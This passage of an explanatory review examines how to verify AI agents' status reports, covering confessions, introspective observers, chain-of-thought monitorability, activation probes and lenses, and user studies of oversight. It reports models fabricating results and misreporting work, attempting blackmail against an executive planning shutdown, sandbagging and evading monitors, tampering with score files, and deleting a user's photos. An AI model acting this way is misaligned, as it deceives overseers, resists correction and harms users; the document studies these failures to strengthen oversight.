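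According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. An agent that never listed the hidden folders, for example, wouldn't know it had missed anything and would have nothing to confess. A confession such as "I did not open nine of the files" therefore gives an overseer good reason to send the agent back, but an empty one is mainly evidence against shortcuts the model had noticed. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and has not trained it at large scale.

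### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) goes further by giving the model a separate role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer uses the same network as the assistant, so it has access to the computation that produced the assistant's answer. The researchers trained it on questions whose answers they could check. In some, it had to predict how the assistant would respond to a prompt. In others, it saw only the prompt and the response and had to infer a hidden instruction, such as "talk like a pirate".

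They then tested it on five kinds of behaviour it had not been trained on, including flattery, cheating on coding tasks and false claims to have run code. In one example, the assistant (Qwen3.6-27B) falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer correctly identified the claim as false. The table gives each method's average AUC (guessing scores 0.5).

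| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Ask the assistant | 0.776 |
| Have another model interpret its activations | 0.796 |
| Have an outside model read the transcript | 0.828 |
| Train the assistant to be honest, then ask it | 0.864 |
| Ask the trained observer | 0.907 |

These labels didn't depend on anyone's reading of the model's internal state. To label flattery, for example, the researchers checked whether the assistant's ethical judgement moved towards the view the user had stated. That makes the comparison more trustworthy than one in which a model grades another model's account of its motives.

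It is less clear that the observer succeeds by reading the internal state. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing the assistant's network helps. But an outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the two may simply have been poor monitors. The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has just learned to predict the assistant. When each method was allowed to reason before answering, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3, an outside model reading the transcript, scored 0.822.

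An AUC of 0.907 would also leave an overseer with many false alarms. A method with roughly that AUC might catch 80% of false reports while flagging 15% of honest ones. If one report in ten is false, 1,000 reports would then produce 80 correct alarms and 135 false ones. That is good enough for choosing which logs to read first. The study tested only yes/no judgements, on one model, and one of its test sets had just 40 items. It did not measure the accuracy of the observer's full-sentence explanations, which an overseer would probably want to rely on.

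Training the observer also made asking the assistant directly much more reliable, raising the AUC from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers can't yet explain this side effect. They still advise developers not to use the observer's answers as a reward for the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

### What the written reasoning discloses

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can contain information that the final report leaves out. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model reasoned that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. The opening sentence, labelled 12, has 11 words. Someone who read only the letter might trust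 the labels, not knowing that the model had decided to approximate.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* cites earlier findings that a model's written reasoning often omits what drove its answer and sometimes contains misleading rationalisations. To measure an omission, researchers have to establish independently that something influenced the model, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

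Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which it learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. In 71% of runs, the model's reasoning included a statement that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed its internal representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", its reasoning included a mention of a test in 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

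Recognising the test therefore influenced what the model did, but in 29% of the ordinary runs its reasoning didn't mention recognising it. The model may not have recognised the test in some of those runs, so this influence went unmentioned in at most 29% of them all. The figure also applies to only one influence in one scenario. A model might disclose that it suspects a test but leave out that it stopped reading files early.

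At least one recent leading model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026). The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, explains that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the model under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, where OpenAI gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card reports significantly lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

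In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to carry out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. It notes that its findings rest largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also notes that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in alignment tests overall.

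In a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is one piece of evidence that Astra behaves better. But if the monitors that raised those flags relied on the chain of thought, a model that disclosed less there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. This problem would not arise if the flags were based on actions alone.

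An overseer can check an agent's report against its written reasoning. If the reasoning contains "there isn't time to read the rest" and the report states that the agent read everything, the overseer has found a contradiction without decoding the agent's internal state. But reasoning that contains no such admission is weak evidence of a complete review, and it is weaker evidence for Astra than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

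### Probes

The simplest way to read activations is a probe, a small model trained to detect one property. Researchers collect activations from cases where they know whether the property is present, and fit a rule such as

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the examples, and *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present.

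*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes earlier research in which a linear probe, a simple model trained on a language model's activations, predicted whether the language model's answers were right. The confidence the language model expressed in writing gave almost no information about this. A model can therefore contain useful signals of error that don't appear in the hedges in its reports, such as "fairly confident". A designer could put the probe's estimate next to the model's own wording and check both against questions whose answers are known.

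That check confirms only that the probe predicts errors, not that the model represents a doubt, since the probe might have learned to recognise difficult subjects. Gurnee and colleagues make a related point, that a probe can recover information from the activations that the model never uses. If agents tend to skip files on long jobs, a probe trained to detect unread files might detect long jobs instead, and flag an agent that had read all 519 files.

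### Models that describe activations in words

A probe answers only one question, which someone has to choose beforehand. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains how it works. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its prompt contains a question in ordinary language and a row of placeholders. Researchers insert the original model's activations into the placeholders, one set for each piece of text that model processed. The oracle then writes an answer.

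To check that oracles don't just repeat the visible text, their developers tested them on information that the activations encoded but the context never stated. Some of the activations came from models with further training, which the oracles had never encountered. This is the right kind of test because the researchers know an answer that a reader of the transcript doesn't.

Oracles' answers are still unreliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks, where about half of the written answers were too generic to check. An overseer who asks what the agent left undone and gets "the model is thinking about completing a task" still doesn't know what was left undone. Oracles can also invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree, but an oracle can make the same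 mistake every time.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* identifies the opposite fault, in which an oracle fails to report a concept that is present in the activations. Further training can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts. So if an oracle doesn't mention unread files, that is not evidence that the model doesn't represent them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that doesn't need people to supply correct descriptions. It turns activations into text, then tries to reconstruct them from that text alone. If the reconstruction is close, the text must have carried much of the information. However, another network does the reconstruction, and it might rely on details of wording that a person would ignore or read differently, so a close reconstruction isn't enough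 to confirm that the overseer has understood the description.

### The words a model is disposed to produce

Gurnee and colleagues avoid training a second model to describe the first. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. They calculate how a small change to the activations *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> at layer ℓ and position *t* would alter the final layer at that position and every later one, *t*′, and average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

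*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub>].

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and apply the model's usual step for turning its final layer into word scores, which produces a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts separates words the model is generally ready to produce from words that happen to come next in one sentence.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. While it counted, a lens used to read its internal state showed "halfway" and then "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer. Such a reading is close to what an overseer would want to compare with a report of "task complete".

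The strongest evidence for the lens comes from changing what it finds and checking whether the model's answer changes too, which a probe's predictive accuracy alone doesn't test. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" component with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

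The replacements worked less well in a broader set of 192 trials, where the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or numbers. The matching answer ranked first in only 76. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected weakly. This may be partly because the lens has one entry for each item in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss a concept that takes several words to name.

### When the report and the work use different information

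In one of the experiments, the model's answers about a passage did not match how it continued the passage, which complicates checking status reports. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish component of its internal state with the French one. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

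The model's statement about the text no longer matched its processing of the text. Gurnee and colleagues found the same mismatch with line lengths. When asked for the number of characters in a line, a model answered 46, and after a replacement it answered 65. The same kind of replacement did not change where the model broke lines when it continued a text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that verbal reports and flexible reasoning depend on a small set of representations, while more routine processing can bypass those representations.

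An overseer who reads those representations may therefore learn what the model is ready to report without learning what guided its work. If an agent's routine for moving through a folder skips some files, and the representation it reports from contains only "done", the lens's output would match the false report. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misbehaviour could bypass the lens, and they do not claim that monitoring with it would be sufficient.

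### One word, several meanings

The lens has nevertheless revealed signs of deception while a model was preparing a false report. In one coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another session, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation".

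"Fake" also appeared when Opus 4.5 read search results that someone had fabricated to test it, and when Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario. In these two cases the word referred to the model's suspicion that someone else was being deceptive, while in the kernel case it referred to the model's own deception. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, so an overseer has to work out from the surrounding text whose deception the word refers to. An overseer who took every "fake" as evidence of the model's own dishonesty would wrongly accuse a model that had only noticed someone else's deception.

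These sessions are selected examples, so they don't show how often the lens raises false alarms. The researchers also gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to models trained in ways that led to cheating and to a baseline model without that training. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent at the start of the cheating models' responses and almost absent from the baseline's. This supports using the lens to screen for models that have acquired a bad disposition, but deciding whether a particular report is true is a different task.

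Another experiment did involve status reports. The researchers took 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to continue each with a brief progress summary. Another model graded the summaries from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average was 0.25. The researchers then trained Haiku to write an ethical reflection when someone interrupted a task to ask for one. After this training, the average fell to 0.07, even though nobody asked for reflections in the test.

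Suppressing the components for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. So the concepts the lens had identified did affect how honest the summaries were. But the experiment tested what causes honesty across many reports, not whether the lens can be used to identify which individual reports are honest, so an overseer couldn't infer from it that a summary is true whenever "honest" appears in the lens.

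Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. In the published commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Those findings are therefore less likely to be specific to Claude, but an overseer would still need error rates for the particular model and task.

### A test that would settle the question

Existing experiments contain most of the parts of a decisive test. Researchers could give an agent a fact that makes its later report false, for example that the file list it is using leaves out a folder. They would then remove that message from the transcript they show to monitors, and pair the run with one where the agent never received the fact but took the same visible actions and wrote the same report. A monitor with only the transcript would do no better than chance at picking out the run with the planted fact, so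 a method that could do it reliably would have to be reading something inside the model.

The method would also have to work on tasks and models that its developers hadn't used to build it, with few false alarms on honest reports. To confirm that the agent was using the decoded information, researchers could add it to the activations or remove it, and see whether the agent's work changed along with its report. For example, if they added the information that a folder was missing, the agent should look for the folder. Finally, people who didn't know what had been planted would have to state, from the decoded output alone, what the agent had left undone.

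If a method passed, overseers could use it in ordinary jobs to check the statement "I noticed nothing else you would want to know", which they cannot check from any log. If no method did better than the monitor with the transcript, the current successes would be due more to good prediction than to reading internal state. A pass would cover only the kinds of fact that researchers understand well enough to plant, so the argument about the two reporters would still apply to facts that no person could recognise.

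## Whether overseers reach the right belief when the evidence is in front of them

Every way of checking a status report, including decoding a model's internal state, ends with a person drawing a conclusion from the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate the work. If people misjudge good evidence, more accurate reports and fuller logs will help less than their supporters expect.

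### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up the charges on a customer's account. Before handing in each function, they had to run automatic checks on it and get a pass.

The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Two of each participant's six tasks had correct code. Two had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The other two had a silent defect, where the code broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

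According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality, so "Passed" was an accurate status report, and participants knew its limits. The experiment tested whether they would look for what the report did not cover.

In the billing task, for instance, the code was supposed to subtract refunds but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

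One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 for analysis. The table shows how each of them ended.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Did further checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
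| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few failures came from not checking at all. Of the 43 defects that remained, 28 did so because people had checked the wrong thing. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to examine.

In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these (86%) and misread the evidence in the other five. This suggests that people usually reach the right belief once they see the decisive evidence. But these participants had mostly found the evidence by designing a relevant test, so they already had some idea of what could go wrong. Someone who received the same output without that idea might well do worse.

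The overall success rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the billing defect in 75% of attempts, but only 8% fixed one that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. The functions were short and the stakes were low, so neither figure predicts how often a professional would catch a defect in a large project.

### Feeling careful and being careful

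Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the work. *Behavioural oversight* is what an observer can see them do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect, which they can fail to do even when they think they evaluated the work well and were seen checking it.

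Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether their oversight had been effective. They rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79%). In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparisons within the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who rated themselves higher than others did not reliably check more. An overseer who feels less thorough than usual has a reason to look again, but an organisation can't pick its best overseers by asking how thorough they are.

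How often overseers check an AI's work can also be a misleading sign of whether they will find its defects. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and in the next three they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Yet they still did extra checking on about 92% of tasks, the same as before. They improved by recognising more defects and probably by choosing better tests, though the evidence for that is weaker. Some of the improvement may also reflect practice or suspicion, since one participant said the results suggested there "might be a trap".

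Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so a long review is not clear evidence of a careful one. People who fixed defects also spent a larger share of the time without typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

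### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people more careful, but the study weakly suggests that the effect is brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people. If they had fixed two more defects, it would have been 27%. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for task difficulty, but the overall success rate was about 40% whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Establishing how quickly vigilance fades would take a larger experiment designed around the order of the tasks.

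### A clearer interface and more confident mistakes

If people mostly look at the wrong thing, a better display might direct them to the right one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a display through three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They started from Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a running text account of each action, and screenshots.

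The first study examined how people used the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Others saw a warning sign and carried on, including one who said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was not using the official website.

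Another participant asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping basket and then added two side dishes. The log listed three items as added, and the participant understood it correctly and believed it. But the basket held only two items, as the browser beside the log showed.

In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct using one of three summaries. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short explanation with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

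People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. That is poor evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price at one step. The flowchart may have encouraged this reasoning by making the plan prominent and the individual steps hard to inspect.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the original interface. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

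| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. Both extra correct judgements were about right answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old interface.

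The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. With the new interface, that difference disappeared, so a user's doubt would no longer be a useful warning.

The study is too small to show that such an interface cannot improve accuracy. Detecting a difference of four percentage points with 80% power would take roughly 1,700 independent judgements for each interface. The estimates for time and confidence are also imprecise. Participants could use the web to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

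The new display might also have failed because it showed a green tick whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even when it had not. A tick looked like an independent check but sometimes repeated the agent's mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence. The result is therefore stronger evidence against summaries built from an agent's own account than against summaries in general.

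### Why long experience may not help

Both studies lasted about an hour, while real overseers may supervise agents for months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this longer supervision makes the problem worse because "oversight degrades the overseer." They say that people who spend their time approving an agent's work gradually lose the attention and skill they need to judge it.

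The argument rests on decades of research into people who supervise automatic systems, in aviation and elsewhere. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when the suggestion is wrong. *Complacency* is the related tendency to monitor a system less closely when it has been reliable. People also lose *situation awareness*, which Sun and colleagues describe as noticing what has happened, understanding what it means and anticipating what may follow. A person who only watches has less reason to keep track of events and may be slow to take over when the system fails.

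In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty as one of the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the routine work and leave people to deal with the rare emergencies. But people keep their skills and stay familiar with the system by doing routine work, so they are least prepared when an emergency comes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme case among its 695 collected incidents. After months of routine use of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds during 37 minutes of his fatal trip.

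Mitchell and colleagues think agents intensify these effects because an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, and repeated requests for approval lead people to stop paying attention. They cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), in which experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The same assumption let silent defects through in the laboratory.

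They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, a tired overseer's approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries could then make later overseers even less critical. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on hurried human judgements made wrong answers more convincing, so part of this loop is possible. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop in a deployed agent.

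Critics can reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved considerably after seeing their first results. Ordinary users, however, seldom get such prompt and complete feedback, so they may keep believing that they caught everything.

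The same study only partly supports the argument. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, so losing programming skill would probably make someone a worse overseer, though the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who rarely did. But a single session can't show whether years of delegation reduce a person's skill. Testing that would require following the same overseers over time.

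### Three failures and their remedies

The 43 surviving defects point to three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some overseers don't look at the evidence. Only six defects survived for this reason, but the participants wore sensors and knew that researchers were studying them. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked. Remedies have to get the person's attention. An organisation can reserve approval requests for consequential steps, rotate overseers and enforce breaks. It can also plant known errors and see whether people catch them, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. This tests directly whether oversight is effective, unlike a record of clicks, which shows only visible activity.

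In 28 of the 43 cases, the overseer looked at the wrong thing. A reminder to be careful would probably have done little for these overseers, because they were already checking. They needed to know which requirements the checks had left untested. In the billing task, the software could have displayed "no test includes a refund" beside the passing result. Sun and colleagues' software is meant to help with this problem by pointing users to consequential decisions, but their benchmark measured how well models found those decisions, not whether people then judged them better. The pointers also need to come from the code or from a record that the agent can't alter, or they will repeat the agent's mistakes, as the green ticks did.

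Preventing the five misreadings requires help with interpretation. Suppose a user enters a £50 charge and a £50 refund, and the program returns £50. The user might take the tidy number as a sign that the program works. If the software required the user to enter the expected total before running the test, the user would enter zero and see the conflict. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar technique, in which people record their own view before seeing the agent's. Comprehension questions could also catch a misreading, but they can't help someone who never found the evidence.

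Overseers who lack the evidence need a better record or display before training can help. Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, limited visibility, from errors that nobody notices. In one of their incidents, a user asked an agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. The agent's final report may not fill such a gap. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their records and found that the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven.

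### An experiment that would measure both sides

None of these studies measures both whether each claim in an agent's status report is true and what the reader believes about it in the same session. Some come close. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues knew which answers were wrong and asked people whether they accepted them, but did not ask what people believed the agent had done. Dissanayake and colleagues knew which code was defective, but measured confidence in the finished solution. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the accuracy of sentences written by an AI system and their own certainty, but the sentences were about facts in the world, not the system's own work.

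Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, compared one system's claims about itself with its users' opinions and its internal records. Nine colleagues used a chat companion called Lita for a month. Lita was supposed to build a picture of each user by combining similar observations, but it never combined any because the software looked for shared words by splitting text at spaces, and the Japanese entries contained no spaces. Lita also discarded 73.6% of its observations about users. Even so, users gave "understood my interests" an average rating at the midpoint of the scale.

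That rating may have been partly fair, since Lita still used the observations it kept. The questionnaire was anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa couldn't match each person's rating to what Lita had stored about them. The study shows that an overall impression can stay favorable despite a hidden fault, but not which individual beliefs were wrong.

A better experiment would use real reports from coding agents, with a complete log that the agents could not alter. Researchers would use the log to determine whether several claims about each job were true, such as "the agent read every file" and "the tests ran on the final version". Participants would estimate the probability that each claim was true before reading the report, after reading it, and after a chance to inspect the evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) provides a partial model, since its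 participants rated an AI system's accuracy from 0 to 100 before a series of tasks with known answers.

Researchers could measure the error in each belief as (*p* − *t*)², where *p* is the probability the user states and *t* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a user is 60% sure that the tests ran on the final version, when in fact they did not. The user's error is 0.36. If the report raises the user's confidence to 95%, the error grows to 0.90, and if the log then lowers that confidence to 10%, the error falls to 0.01. Comparing the errors at each stage would show how much the report misled the user and how much the log corrected the mistake.

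The software would also record which log entries each person opened. Someone who kept a false belief may have opened no entries, opened only irrelevant ones, or opened the decisive entry and remained confident, in which case they probably misread it. The researchers should show the decisive entry to a randomly chosen half of the participants, because people who find it themselves may understand it better. They should also ask participants whether the code is fit to release, since someone can know exactly what the agent did and still misjudge the result.

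The questions could distort the results, because asking whether the tests ran on the final version would prompt people to check. Some participants should therefore answer only after deciding whether to accept the work. False reports should also be fairly rare, because people who expect a false claim in every report will be unusually alert. Participants should learn the right answers only at the end. If 200 participants each read 20 reports, and one report in ten contains a false claim, the researchers would have 400 readings of false reports.

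If the people who received the decisive entry nearly always corrected their beliefs, developers would do best to find such entries and show them to overseers. If many still held the wrong belief, better records would not be enough, and developers would have to change how they explain the evidence or who reviews it.
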